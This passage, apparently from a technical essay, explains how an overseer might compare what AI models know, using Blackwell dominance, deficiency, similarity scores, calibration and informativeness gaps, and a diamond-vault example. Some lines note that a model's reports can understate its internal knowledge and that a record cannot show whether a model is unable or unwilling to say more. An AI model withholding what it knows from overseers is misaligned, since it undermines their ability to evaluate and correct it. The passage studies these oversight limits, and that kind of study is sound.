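Finally, a correlation with average performance is much weaker than dominance. The embedder SFR-Embedding-Mistral had the highest score and the best leaderboard average, 67.6 compared with 66.8 for GritLM-7B, but GritLM-7B was better at classification, 79.5 to 78.3. Ranking models by score can also put them in the wrong order for average performance. all-mpnet-base-v2 scored slightly below a version of SimCSE, 0.49 to 0.50, although its leaderboard average was almost nine points higher.

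The correlation varies even more across individual molecular tasks. It was 0.96 for predicting whether a molecule inhibits a certain liver enzyme, but only 0.07 for predicting skin reactions. The skin task had just 404 molecules, and correlations were generally weaker for tasks with fewer than 1,000. Some of the failures may therefore reflect noisy task results rather than a bad ranking, though an overseer with little data would face the same noise.

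In *Statistical Deficiency for Task Inclusion Estimation*, Fosse, Béchet and colleagues (2025) used the method to compare tasks instead of models. They worked with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which are somewhat newer language models but still far behind those of late 2026. They trained a separate version of each model for each of five tasks, from finding grammatical subjects to summarizing a document, and tested how well one version's internal states predicted another's. If the version trained on task U predicts the version trained on task V better than the reverse, they infer that U includes V.

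Averaged over the models, the results roughly matched the order the researchers expected, with summarization at the top. But in a simpler test with a known answer, the results were the reverse of what they should have been. The researchers trained small networks to check whether a given character matched the first character of a sequence, to check whether one matched the last, or to do both. The network for the combined task should predict the other two better than they predict it. The first-character network scored 0.236 at predicting the combined one, compared with 0.188 in the other direction. For the last-character network, the scores were 0.223 and 0.175.

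Fosse and colleagues explain that the combined network's internal states vary more, which raises the score of any network that predicts them. An overseer who compared the two directions could therefore mistake the less knowledgeable model for the better one. The researchers call their language experiments a proof of concept and plan to estimate deficiency directly.

### Why similarity scores cannot say who knows more

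Researchers more often compare networks using symmetric similarity scores. To calculate one, they give both networks the same inputs and compare the resulting internal states. Common choices are centered kernel alignment (CKA), canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and the Procrustes distance, which is measured after rotating one set of states to fit the other as closely as possible.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that these scores, usually explained in terms of geometry, also measure how well linear decoders fitted to the two networks agree. They assign a random target number to each input and fit the best linear decoder for these targets to each network, with a penalty that keeps the decoder from becoming too large. The targets must be uncorrelated across inputs and have equal variance. The agreement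 between the two decoders' outputs, averaged over random targets and rescaled to a maximum of 1, equals linear CKA if the penalty is on the decoder's weights and a common CCA score if it is on the size of the decoder's output.

The Procrustes distance is a stricter test of similarity than comparing the average outputs of linear decoders. If the distance between two networks' internal states is small, linear decoders for the two networks must give similar outputs on average. The outputs can be similar even when the distance is large, unless most of the variation in the internal states lies in a few directions.

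This gives the scores a clear meaning in terms of decisions, but it also shows why we can't use them to tell which model knows more. They measure whether two decoders agree, and swapping the networks doesn't change the score. They also average over tasks, so a large difference on one important task may have little effect on the score.

Suppose one model stores four independent random bits, each coded as -1 or 1, and another stores only the first of them. Their linear CKA is 1/√4 = 0.5. It is also 0.5 for two models that store two such bits each and have one in common. In the first pair, the four-bit model dominates the other, since it stores the same bit and three more. In the second, each model stores a bit that the other lacks, so neither dominates. An overseer could therefore safely retire the one-bit model but neither of the two-bit models, and CKA doesn't show this difference.

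This failure also occurs without averaging. Harvey and colleagues give formulas for the tasks on which the decoders agree most and least, and these are symmetric too. Finding out which model could replace the other requires a separate test in each direction.

Stitching provides such a test. Almudévar and Ortega score a stitch from one network into another by dividing the stitched network's accuracy by the second network's own accuracy. They also show that the extra log loss from the best stitch measures the usable information about the task that the second network's state has and the first one's lacks. In the four-bit example, stitching from the larger model into the smaller one would work for any task, but the reverse would fail on tasks that need the missing bits. They then combine the two directions by taking the lower result. This is sensible for measuring similarity, but the combined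 score doesn't show which direction produced it, which an overseer needs to know. Stitching also keeps the second network's remaining layers fixed, so it tests only one task and one way of doing it.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues describe a different limitation in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, a critique from May 2026. They trained small image classifiers to recognize handwritten digits, some with an extra objective that pushed individual neurons to specialize in particular digits. Both kinds of network were about 98.5% accurate, and the extra objective left their similarity scores almost unchanged. CKA, for example, was 0.976 with and without it.

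Yet the networks differed internally. Neurons in the specialized networks responded more selectively, and neurons that preferred the same digit were more strongly connected. The researchers' own measure of how the neurons were organized fell from 0.958 to 0.502. The specialized networks were less accurate on heavily blurred images (28.2% versus 31.8%).

The internal differences are less of a problem for comparing knowledge than for explaining how a network works. The difference in the blur result is small, but it matters more to an overseer because it shows that similarity on one set of inputs does not always carry over to another. Bertram and colleagues conclude that their results limit what these scores can support but do not invalidate the scores.

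### Models with random internal states

Some networks turn an input into a probability distribution instead of a fixed list of numbers. A variational autoencoder, for example, compresses an image into a distribution, draws a random point from it and tries to reconstruct the image from that point. Two images with overlapping distributions may produce the same point, so even an unrestricted decoder can't always determine which image the point came from. Such models therefore need not tie, and the overseer doesn't have to choose how much noise to add.

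Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett (2025), in *Comparing the Information Content of Probabilistic Representation Spaces*, propose two measures for such models. They extend methods for comparing two ways of sorting data into groups to cases where the groups overlap. To estimate the measures, they record how well each model distinguishes the items in a sample of the data. The method is meant for models that convey only a few bits.

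One study found that separately trained models often had the same pieces of information in individual dimensions, and that the information in their full internal states was consistent despite variation during training. It also used its comparison measures to combine several weak models into one. Classic measures for comparing groupings, such as normalized mutual information, are symmetric. They can show that two models divide the data in similar ways, but an overseer would still need deficiency or another directional measure to decide which model to keep.

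Whether one noisy model dominates another can depend on what the overseer already knows. Darrin and colleagues describe two embedders that each signal an unknown number plus Gaussian noise, with one's noise a fixed fraction of the other's. If the amount of noise is known, the more precise embedder dominates, because adding the right amount of extra noise to its signal imitates the other. If the amount is unknown, the two are incomparable, because no single kernel can add the right amount for every possible noise level.

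Akdemir (2025), in *Le Cam Distortion*, uses the same idea to adapt a model trained on good data to work on poor data. A common approach is to train the model to represent both kinds of data in the same way. If one camera is sharp and the other blurry, this may force the model to discard details that only the sharp camera captures. Akdemir instead trains a kernel to make the sharp images look like the blurry ones, then trains a model on the imitations. This only requires the deficiency to be small in one direction, from sharp to blurry.

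The "Le Cam distortion" of the title is the larger of the two deficiencies between a pair of experiments. It is 0.233 for A and C, but you can't tell from that number alone that A is the better substitute. Akdemir argues against minimizing this symmetric quantity when one source is better than the other. His notation is inconsistent, since he defines the first experiment as the one that imitates the other but later reverses the order when describing his method.

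In an image classification experiment, his method kept the original accuracy of 81.2% on the good images, while accuracy fell by 34.7% with CycleGAN, a method that translates images from one style to another. Part of this advantage arises because his method imitates the poor images and leaves the good ones unchanged. A more direct test of the theory is how well the imitations prepare a model for the poor images, which depends on how accurate the imitations are.

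That accuracy is hard to establish. Akdemir trains the kernel by minimizing maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two samples that is easier to estimate than total variation. He acknowledges that the resulting guarantees hold only if the allowed kernels include a good enough one and the estimate of the difference is reliable. His method also doesn't require labels for the poor data. Deficiency compares the two experiments separately in each state of the world, but without labels one can compare only the overall mixtures. At even odds, for example, swapping "present" and "gone" in A's signal leaves its overall frequencies unchanged. An imitation that swapped them would pass a test without labels and give the overseer the wrong answer 90% of the time.

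## Comparing what models report

Probes and measures of deficiency require access to a model's internal states, which an overseer often lacks. Many companies let customers send questions to a model but not look inside it. If the answers include probabilities, such as a 90% chance that the diamond is still in the vault, the overseer can compare two models by checking those probabilities against what happened.

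### Calibration and the test for dominance

A model is *calibrated* if the events it gives a probability of p happen a fraction p of the time. On nights when a calibrated model reports a 90% probability that the diamond is there, it is there nine times out of ten. The model's reports can therefore serve directly as posteriors.

A calibrated model can still be uninformative. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who always reports the long-run frequency of rain. This forecaster is calibrated, but people could make better decisions with forecasts that vary with the weather. Statisticians call the informativeness of forecasts sharpness or refinement. It is harder to stay calibrated while making more informative predictions.

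For a question with two possible answers, there is a simple test of whether one calibrated model dominates another on the same cases. Let F(p) be the share of a model's reports that are at or below p, and add up F from 0 to t:

S(t) = ∫₀ᵗ F(p) dp.

Model P dominates model Q exactly when P's curve S is at least as high as Q's at every t between 0 and 1. QuantEcon's lecture explains why this is enough. Any convex function is a straight line plus a mixture of functions max(p - t, 0). The straight line makes no difference, because two calibrated models have the same average report. Each max function is the value of choosing between doing nothing and taking an action that is worth taking only if the probability p is above t. So if P is at least as good for every threshold t, it is at least as good for every decision.

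Curves that never cross seem to be uncommon. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) considers a similar test for forecasts of averages, based on the Lorenz curves that economists use to study inequality. One calibrated forecaster dominates another if their Lorenz curves do not cross, but the paper calls this "very rare in practice".

### The informativeness gap

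When the curves cross, an overseer may want to know how large an advantage each model can have over the other. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Measuring Informativeness Gap of (Mis)Calibrated Predictors*, define the *informativeness gap* of P over Q as the largest payoff advantage that P has over Q in any decision problem of a fixed scale. They fix the scale by requiring that each action's payoff differ by at most 1 between the two outcomes. This is looser than requiring all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, because an action's payoff can be raised or lowered by any amount, as long as the change is the same in both outcomes.

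For calibrated models, the gap is twice the largest difference between the curves:

gap(P, Q) = 2 × max over t of [S_P(t) - S_Q(t)].

It is zero exactly when Q dominates P. The proof shows that the largest advantage occurs in a decision whose value is |p - t| for some threshold t. The factor of 2 appears because |p - t| equals 2 × max(t - p, 0) plus the linear term p - t, and the average of max(t - p, 0) is S(t).

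Suppose the vault models report their posteriors, and the diamond is equally likely to be there or gone. A reports 0.9 half the time and 0.1 half the time. C reports 2/3 three quarters of the time and 0 otherwise.

| Threshold t | S for A | S for C | Twice the difference, A minus C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.025 | -0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.15 |
| 2/3 | 0.283 | 0.167 | 0.233 |
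| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The gap of A over C is 0.233, and the gap of C over A is 0.05. Both are positive, as they must be for incomparable models. The curves cross at t = 0.2, where the ranking changed in the alarm example. When a false alarm loses four times what a correct one gains, the overseer should raise the alarm only if the probability that the diamond is there is below 0.2.

The 0.233 comes from a bet in which the overseer acts either as if the diamond is present or as if it is gone. The overseer wins the stake if right and loses it if wrong. The stake is 1/3 if the diamond is there and 2/3 if it isn't. The average payoff is 0.4 with A and about 0.167 with C, a difference of about 0.233.

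With two states at even odds, these gaps always equal the deficiencies between the same models. But deficiency covers every prior, while the gap depends on how common each outcome is. If only one night in a hundred has a theft, the gap of C over A is about 0.009 and the gap of A over C is about 0.007, so C now has the larger advantage. An overseer who measures the gap on a test set with equal numbers of thefts and ordinary nights could therefore choose the wrong model for a vault where thefts are rare.

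Feng and Tang also express the gap as a *relaxed earth mover's distance*. The ordinary earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution of reports into another, counting how much probability moves and how far. In the relaxed version, moves in opposite directions from the same report cancel out. Splitting B's report of 0.74 into A's reports of 0.9 and 0.1, in proportions that average 0.74, therefore adds nothing to the distance, and the gap of B over A is zero. The ordinary distance would count these moves even though B has no advantage.

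### When reports are miscalibrated

Real models are rarely calibrated, so Feng and Tang extend the gap to a decision maker who takes every report at face value. Let κ(p) be how often the event happens when the model reports p, and f(p) how often the model reports p. The corrected curve is

S(t) + ∫₀ᵗ (p - κ(p)) f(p) dp,

and the gap is again twice the largest difference. This expression simplifies to the average of t - y over all cases, with y equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and with cases where the report was above t counted as zero. An overseer can therefore estimate the gap from pairs of reports and outcomes alone. Halving the error takes about four times as many pairs. (The estimator in Feng and Tang's theorem on sample size omits the factor of 2.)

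Their main example is a place where it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always says 50%, which is calibrated but uninformative. A second says 0% on 99% of dry days and 100% on 99% of rainy days. On the remaining days, it says 49% when the actual frequency of rain is 51%, and 51% when the frequency is 49%. This forecaster is slightly miscalibrated, yet it is at least as good as the constant one in every decision problem and better in many. The rows of their table for this example add up to 1.09 instead of 1, apparently because the middle entries are missing a zero.

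Feng and Tang then describe a third forecaster, which predicts a 1% chance of rain on every dry day and a 99% chance on every rainy day. By their own formula, it never does worse than the constant forecaster, although they say it does in some decisions. For example, someone who takes precautions whenever the chance of rain is above 0.5% will take them every day with either forecaster. For any threshold between 1% and 99%, the third forecaster leads to the right choice every day.

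Their broader point holds if the error is overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster says 0% on half of all days and 100% on the other half, but it rains on 1% of the 0% days and 99% of the 100% days. Someone who can avoid a loss of 1 from rain by spending 0.001 on protection should buy it every day, as they would with the constant forecaster. If they trust the overconfident forecaster, they go unprotected on the 0% days, and their average cost rises from 0.001 to 0.0055. The gap of the constant forecaster over this one is 0.01.

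The third forecaster and the overconfident one both have an *expected calibration error* (ECE) of one percentage point. ECE is the average distance between the reported probability and how often the event happens. Yet only one of them ever does worse than a forecaster with no information. Feng and Tang prove that the gap between two models is at most the relaxed earth mover's distance between their reports plus both calibration errors. A small calibration error therefore adds little to this bound, but it doesn't show which model is better.

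Small changes in reports can also change the gap a lot. Suppose a model reports 51% for events that never happen and 49% for events that always do. Its reports are within one percentage point of those of a forecaster that always reports 50%, but that forecaster has a gap of 0.51 over it, because many decisions change at a threshold between 49% and 50%. Feng and Tang use this kind of example to prove that no measure can both track the gap and change smoothly with the reports.

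Instead of taking reports at face value, an overseer with a long enough record could learn what each one means and replace p with κ(p). The model that assigns 51% to events that never happen would then be perfectly informative. So a face-value comparison can rank a model low for expressing its knowledge badly.

### Language models as forecasters

Feng and Tang tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus, all well behind the best language models of late 2026. For two weather questions, such as whether it would rain that day, the models received five measurements, including humidity and air pressure. For eight Bitcoin questions, they received recent prices and trading volumes and estimated the chance that the closing price would rise by a given amount, from $100 to $3,000 or from 0.5% to 4%. Each model gave one probability per case.

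This gave 60 comparisons, from six pairs of models on ten questions. Exact dominance was rare, but in more than 80% of the comparisons the gap in at least one direction was 0.05 or less, so one model was never much worse than the other. In essentially all the comparisons, the gap in at least one direction was within a tolerance of 0.1, and in nearly 60% the gap in the other direction was above 0.1.

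Two cases show how the gap differs from standard scores such as the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Question | Model | Brier score | ECE | Gap over the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain that day | Gemini | 0.232 | 0.365 | 0.215 |
| Rain that day | Qwen | 0.252 | 0.358 | 0.082 |
| Bitcoin up by $100 | Gemini | 0.284 | 0.168 | 0.118 |
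| Bitcoin up by $100 | GPT-4o mini | 0.283 | 0.164 | 0.042 |

On rain, Gemini has the better Brier score, but Qwen has the better calibration error. On Bitcoin, the two models are almost tied on both measures. Feng and Tang prefer Gemini in both cases because its gap is larger. Gemini's advantage on rain is greatest at a threshold of 0.65, where 82% of its forecasts were on the same side as the observed frequency of rain, compared with 60% of Qwen's.

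Choosing the model with the larger gap is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the decisions ahead, but a larger gap doesn't establish dominance. Qwen was better at thresholds below about 0.5, with its greatest advantage at 0.23. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 23% should have used Qwen.

The results are also little evidence of how good either model was. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than Qwen's score on rain and both models' scores on Bitcoin. Some of the smaller gaps may be noise. The Bitcoin data cover about 400 days, and if two models would lead to different decisions on 40% of them, the estimated gap at a single threshold has a standard error of about 0.03. Taking the largest gap over all thresholds biases the estimate upwards.

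### What recalibration did to usefulness

Developers often adjust a model's probabilities after training to make them better calibrated. Feng and Tang tried six common methods on the same forecasts, fitting each on 45% of the data and testing it on the rest. They measured the gap of the original reports over the adjusted ones, which is the most someone could lose by switching to the adjusted reports.

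At a tolerance of 0.05, temperature scaling failed in nearly half of the cases. This may be because it uses a single number to move all of a model's probabilities towards 50% or all of them away from it. If a model assigns 60% to events that happen 30% of the time and 20% to events that happen 10% of the time, moving the first probability towards 50% also raises the second, which is already too high. Histogram binning, which replaces all the probabilities in a range with a single one, failed in roughly 30% of the cases. The most reliable method was scaling-binning, which fits a smooth correction before sorting the probabilities into groups.

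In Blackwell's terms, each of these adjustments is a kernel applied to the report, so it can't add information. Temperature scaling loses none, because anyone who knows the temperature can reverse it. Binning can lose information by merging reports that meant different things. Both can still help or harm someone who treats the reported numbers as accurate probabilities.

Feng and Tang also changed the fitting procedure to penalize lost usefulness. This improved temperature scaling at every tolerance, but it improved the two other methods they modified only at some tolerances.

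### How the treatment threshold changes the ranking

Two calibrated systems can have the same Brier score and still suit different decisions. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, November 2026), a study of how people judge images of white blood cells, gives an example with two hypothetical systems. Each estimates the probability that a cell is a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. Half of all cells in the example are blasts.

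The first system reports 0 for one sixth of the cells, 1 for another sixth, and 1/2 for the rest. The second reports about 0.21 for half of the cells and 0.79 for the other half. Both sets of reports have variance 1/12, so the systems have the same Brier score.

Suppose a doctor intervenes when the probability is above a threshold t. Intervening has a payoff of 1 - t if the cell is a blast and -t if it isn't, and doing nothing has a payoff of 0.

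| Threshold for intervening | Value of first system | Value of second system |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.292 | 0.269 |
| 1/2 | 0.083 | 0.144 |

The first system is better when the doctor's threshold for intervening is below about 0.32, because it clears some patients with certainty. The second is better between about 0.32 and 0.68. At a threshold of 1/2, for example, the first system's many reports of 1/2 are useless. Above about 0.68, the first system is better again because it diagnoses some patients with certainty. The informativeness gap is about 0.07 for the first system over the second and 0.12 in the other direction. A hospital that knows its threshold doesn't need either gap, since it can directly compare the two systems' values at that threshold.

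The study's experiment separates calibration from information. In it, 300 novices judged cells before and after seeing the predictions of a neural network that was about 94% accurate. One group saw the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the first group became better calibrated when later tested without the network. Their calibration error, an average squared difference, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. To check whether they had also learned to tell the cells apart, Hegeman and colleagues recalibrated everyone's judgments and applied the test based on the curves S. The later judgments were barely more informative than the earlier ones, and the improvement was about the same in all three groups. The first group had learned to be less certain in general, but not which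 cells to be less certain about. This part of the analysis was exploratory and relied on reading graphs.

### Why a ranking of reports is not a ranking of internal states

All three groups saw the output of the same network. The original and recalibrated probabilities carry the same information apart from rounding, because each can be converted into the other. The labels carry less, since they don't distinguish a confident "blast" from a doubtful one. An overseer who compared the labels with the probabilities might conclude that they came from two networks, one of which knew less.

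A model computes its report from its internal states, perhaps with some randomness that is independent of the state of the world. This computation is a kernel, so the report is a garbling of the internal states. By Blackwell's theorem, the report can't be more useful to an unrestricted decoder than the internal states are. Feng and Tang treat the forecaster as a black box, so their gap compares only reports.

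That step can reverse a ranking. In the vault, A's internal state dominates B's. Suppose B reports its posterior, but A's reporting step swaps "present" and "gone" 30% of the time. A's reports are then right with probability

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66,

compared with 0.74 for B's. If A states 66% or 34% accordingly, both models are perfectly calibrated. B's reports now dominate A's, with a gap of 0.08, even though A's internal state has a gap of 0.16 over B's. Nothing in the record of reports and outcomes would reveal this. A model that always reported 50% would also be calibrated at even odds, however much it knew, and the record wouldn't show whether it was unable or unwilling to say more.

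Reports set a lower limit on what a model knows, because its internal states are at least as useful as its reports for every decision. To show that A could replace B, the overseer also needs an upper limit on what B knows. B's input provides one, because B's internal state is a garbling of that input, but A's reports will rarely be as informative as the whole input. B's reports provide only a lower limit, and a probe of its internal state may miss something B knows.

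A report is a garbling of all the internal states that went into it, taken together, but it may not be a garbling of the single state that the overseer probes. If a model searches the web or reasons at length before answering, its report may contain information that was missing from an earlier internal state. A report may also be more useful than the internal state it came from if the overseer has limited decoders, as with the decrypted message.

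An overseer who sees only reports can still influence how much they leave out. For example, asking about the cameras may reveal something that asking about the diamond did not.

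## When the overseer chooses the questions

An overseer who chooses the questions also chooses the decisions on which to compare the models. Blackwell's order ranks one model above another only if it is at least as good for every decision, so A and C are incomparable because each is better for some. Suppose a theft is as likely as not, and the overseer knows that the harm from a false alarm will never be more than four times the benefit of a correct one. Then A is at least as good as C for every alarm the overseer might set.

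One model dominates another *on a class* of decision problems if it is at least as valuable in every problem in the class. Removing problems from a class can remove exceptions to a ranking, so the smaller class ranks at least as many pairs of models. A class with a single problem ranks every pair. But the ranking may not hold outside the class. If the loss from a false alarm later rises to ten times the gain, A is worth nothing and C is worth 0.25.

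The overseer could instead keep every decision and ask which model is better for most of them. *Natural Abstraction*, an Alignment Forum post about when different goals require the same information, points out that such comparisons can be circular. Suppose there are three equally likely decisions, and three models rank 1-2-3 on the first, 2-3-1 on the second and 3-1-2 on the third. Model 1 then beats model 2 on two of the three decisions, model 2 beats model 3 on two, and model 3 beats model 1 on two. Comparing average payoffs avoids this circularity, but the overseer then has to specify how likely each decision is and how much it matters.

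### Monotone decisions

Many decision problems are *monotone*, meaning that the states and the actions are both ordered, and higher actions become more attractive in higher states. For example, a hotter vault needs more cooling. In *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*, Cheng and Kim (2026) study an order that Lehmann proposed in 1988, which compares experiments on monotone problems only. The signals must also be ordered, so that a higher signal is always stronger evidence for higher states.

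Liu's two experiments, P and Q, show how much this can change. P does not dominate Q at any sample size. Suppose the three states are temperatures.

| Temperature | P: "low" | P: "high" | Q: "low" | Q: "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 4/5 | 1/5 | 11/15 | 4/15 |
| Normal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Hot | 1/5 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |

No kernel turns P into Q, but a rule that depends on the temperature can. It changes one "low" in twelve to "high" when the vault is cold, one "high" in four to "low" when it is hot, and nothing when the temperature is normal. Every change moves the signal away from the true temperature, so none can help an overseer who wants more cooling at higher temperatures. Cheng and Kim call such a rule a *monotone quasi-garbling*. Its noise can depend on the state, as long as it shifts signals upwards more in low states than in high ones. P is at least as valuable as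 Q in every monotone problem exactly when such a rule turns P into Q.

Suppose the three temperatures are equally likely, and switching on the cooling gains 1 if the vault is hot, loses 1 if it is cold and otherwise has no effect. This decision is worth 0.2 with P and 0.11 with Q. Q beat P in the earlier decision, which was to say whether the state was the middle one. An overseer might face that decision when considering whether to call an engineer about an abnormal temperature. It isn't monotone, because the engineer is needed at both extremes.

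Lehmann's order also ranks the two measuring instruments in his own example, which Blackwell's order cannot do. The less precise instrument's reading is the other's with the error made 50% larger. Only someone who already knew the true quantity could convert one reading into the other this way.

The Lehmann order's main weakness for an overseer is that someone who has P can't use it to produce Q's signal, as they could if Q were a garbling of P. They therefore have no fallback if a decision turns out not to be monotone. The order also requires signals that can be ranked so that higher signals are evidence of higher values. An internal state that marks the temperature only as "abnormal" is evidence for both extremes, and Lehmann's order can't compare a model that has such states with any other.

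Cheng and Kim show that mutual information respects the Lehmann order, so if P carries fewer bits than Q about the temperature, P can't be at least as good as Q for every monotone decision. The value of the engineer decision respects Blackwell's order but not Lehmann's. It is never lower under an experiment that dominates in Blackwell's order, but here it is higher under Q, even though P dominates Q in Lehmann's order.

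With only two states, considering only monotone problems doesn't change which experiments can be ranked. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance with Only Two States of the World*, proves this for a slightly different definition, in which a problem is monotone if no action has a higher payoff in the first state than in the second. Subtracting a large enough constant from every payoff in the first state makes any decision problem monotone in this sense. It also lowers the value of every experiment by the same amount, so the ranking is unchanged. Börgers then shows that it is enough to check yes-or-no decisions with a single threshold, like the alarm. These are also monotone in Lehmann's sense, so Blackwell's and Lehmann's orders coincide when the only question is whether the diamond is present or gone. Cheng and Kim credit this result to a 2007 paper by Jewitt.

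### Why narrower orders have no garbling test

Blackwell's order is convenient because searching for one kernel replaces checking infinitely many decision problems. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, identified which other orders have this property. They describe each decision problem by its value at every possible belief, and each change in information by a rule that moves beliefs. An order can be described both by value functions and by such rules exactly when its class of value functions is *closed under taking maxima*. This means that if v and w are in the class, so is the function that equals the larger of the two at each belief.

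One half of the argument is short. Suppose no allowed rule for moving beliefs lowers the average of v or the average of w, whatever the starting belief. After a move, the average of the maximum of v and w is at least the average of each, and those averages are at least the starting values of v and w. The average of the maximum is therefore at least its starting value. So any order that comes from rules for moving beliefs must respect the maximum too.

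In terms of decisions, taking the maximum means letting the overseer choose from two menus of actions combined. If the overseer follows Bayes' rule, the class has to include problems with only one action, whose value is linear in the belief. Maxima of linear functions generate all the convex functions, so the class has to include every decision problem. So no order weaker than Blackwell's can meet the condition, including Lehmann's. Lehmann's quasi-garblings are not an exception, because they depend on the state as well as the belief.

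Stricter orders can meet it. In one of Yang and Yang's examples, the only allowed changes in information are those that preserve someone's privacy. But an overseer who wants to rank more pairs of models must replace the general garbling test with another way to check the class, such as Lehmann's condition.

### Testing for dominance

If Q is worth more than P in even one decision problem, then P does not dominate Q. The overseer can compute such a problem instead of guessing. When the linear program for the kernel has no solution, its dual (a second linear program built from the same numbers) gives a payoff for each state and signal. These are the payoffs v(s, y) from the proof of Blackwell's theorem.

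This assumes that the overseer knows both tables. With real networks, the overseer usually has trained probes instead, and a probe's performance is only a lower bound on what an internal state is worth. If the probe on Q does better, the probe on P may just be bad. To show that P does not dominate Q, the overseer also needs an upper bound for P, for instance from a class of probes so simple that training reliably finds the best one. The conclusion then holds relative to that class.

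Passing tests is weaker evidence. Suppose an overseer compares A and C in decisions with thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.8. In each decision, acting is worthwhile only if the probability that the diamond is there is below the threshold. A ties with C at 0.2 and is better at the other six thresholds. But A does not dominate C, because C is better at 0.1, which the overseer did not test.

A longer list of thresholds would catch this failure but would still miss others. Suppose no threshold on the list lies between 0.41 and 0.49. One model reports 0.41 and 0.49 equally often, while another reports 0.45 in all those cases and otherwise agrees with the first. Both models lead to the same action in every test, so the second passes every test against the first even though it is strictly less informative. Any finite list of thresholds leaves gaps where this can happen.

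The problem is that the overseer wrote the list without looking at the models. Börgers shows that with two states, if the overseer knows P's posteriors, testing at those posteriors is enough. P's curve S, which gives P's value at each threshold, is straight between neighbouring posteriors. Q's curve never bends downwards, so if it is no higher than P's at both ends of a straight stretch, it can't rise above P's in between. An overseer needs only the thresholds 0.1 and 0.9 to find out whether A dominates a rival, and C fails the test at 0.1. But the overseer has to draw up a new list for each model, and a network with thousands of distinct posteriors needs thousands of tests. With more than two states, looking for the kernel is usually simpler.

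### How finely to describe the world

The overseer also decides what counts as a state of the world. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which this choice changes the ranking. In a version set in a vault, the diamond may be genuine, swapped for a copy, or missing. Two models, F and G, each have one internal state for "quiet" and one for "alert".

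| State of the world | Prior | F: "quiet" | F: "alert" | G: "quiet" | G: "alert" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3/8 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy | 3/8 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Missing | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If we describe the vault only as occupied or empty, the row for "occupied" is the average of the first two rows, because a genuine diamond and a copy are equally likely.

| State of the world | Prior | F: "quiet" | F: "alert" | G: "quiet" | G: "alert" |
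|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Empty | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two models are identical in this description. F also can't tell a genuine diamond from a copy, so everything it knows about the three states comes from whether the vault is occupied. One might conclude that G is at least as good as F for any decision about the three states.

But suppose the overseer can either have a jeweller examine the vault's contents, which gains 1 if there is a copy, or search for a thief, which gains 1 if the diamond is missing. Every other outcome gains 0. With F, the best plan is to call the jeweller after "quiet" and search after "alert". Each signal occurs half the time and the chosen action succeeds half the time, so F is worth 1/2. With G, the diamond is usually genuine after "quiet", and the jeweller finds a copy only a quarter of the time. After "alert",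 either action succeeds half the time. G is therefore worth 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/8.

G carries about 0.66 bits of information about the three states, and F carries only 0.31. Much of G's extra information identifies genuine diamonds, but neither action gains anything when the diamond is genuine.

Rauh and colleagues present the result in another way that they also find paradoxical. G's table would become F's if someone replaced the contents of an occupied vault at random with a genuine diamond or a copy before G saw the footage. This scrambling always lowers mutual information, yet here it makes the signal more useful.

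A commenter on Flint's post about the paper replied that the paradox mixes two kinds of task. The two models tie when the payoffs can depend only on whether the vault is occupied, and F beats G when the payoffs can also depend on whether the object is genuine. The second kind of task can't be expressed in the coarser description, so the two comparisons don't conflict. The scrambling changes how the world produces the signal, and nothing prevents someone from doing better in the changed world.

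The reply is right. Someone who thinks only about whether the vault is occupied or empty might average the jeweller's payoff over genuine diamonds and copies, which gives 1/2 whenever the vault is occupied. Both models then appear to be worth 1/2. That is correct for F, whose signal is unrelated to whether the object is genuine. It is 1/8 too high for G, because G's "quiet" signal is most common when the jeweller would find nothing.

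Merging states is therefore safe if no payoff varies within a merged group, and it is then another way of restricting the class of decisions. If P dominates Q on the detailed states, it also dominates Q on the merged ones, because averaging rows preserves the relation Q = PK. An overseer who is unsure which distinctions will matter should start with the detailed states, and accept that fewer models will be comparable.

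### Is every piece of information useful?

The same commenter's deeper objection was that every piece of information is useful for some decision, so we can't tell which information is relevant by looking at decisions.

The premise is literally true. If a signal ever changes the posterior, a bet with a threshold between two of the possible posteriors makes the signal valuable. A model that records only the colour of the vault's walls is valuable to someone betting on the colour. But this bet requires states that differ in wall colour. If the only states are "present" and "gone", and wall colour is unrelated to theft, both rows of the model's table are the same, and no payoffs can give the signal any value. So an overseer can exclude irrelevant information, but mostly through the choice of states.

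The commenter claims that narrowing the payoffs or limiting computation would help Shannon's measures just as much. This seems right for computation, since usable information is a version of mutual information for a limited reader, but it is less convincing for payoffs. Mutual information with the diamond's location is zero exactly when a signal is useless for every decision about that location, so it is as good as Blackwell's order at detecting whether a signal carries any relevant information. But A carries more bits than C and is still useless to an overseer who loses 19 from each false alarm. Making the number of bits reflect this would require replacing entropy with the expected loss from the alarm, and the result would just be the value of a decision problem.

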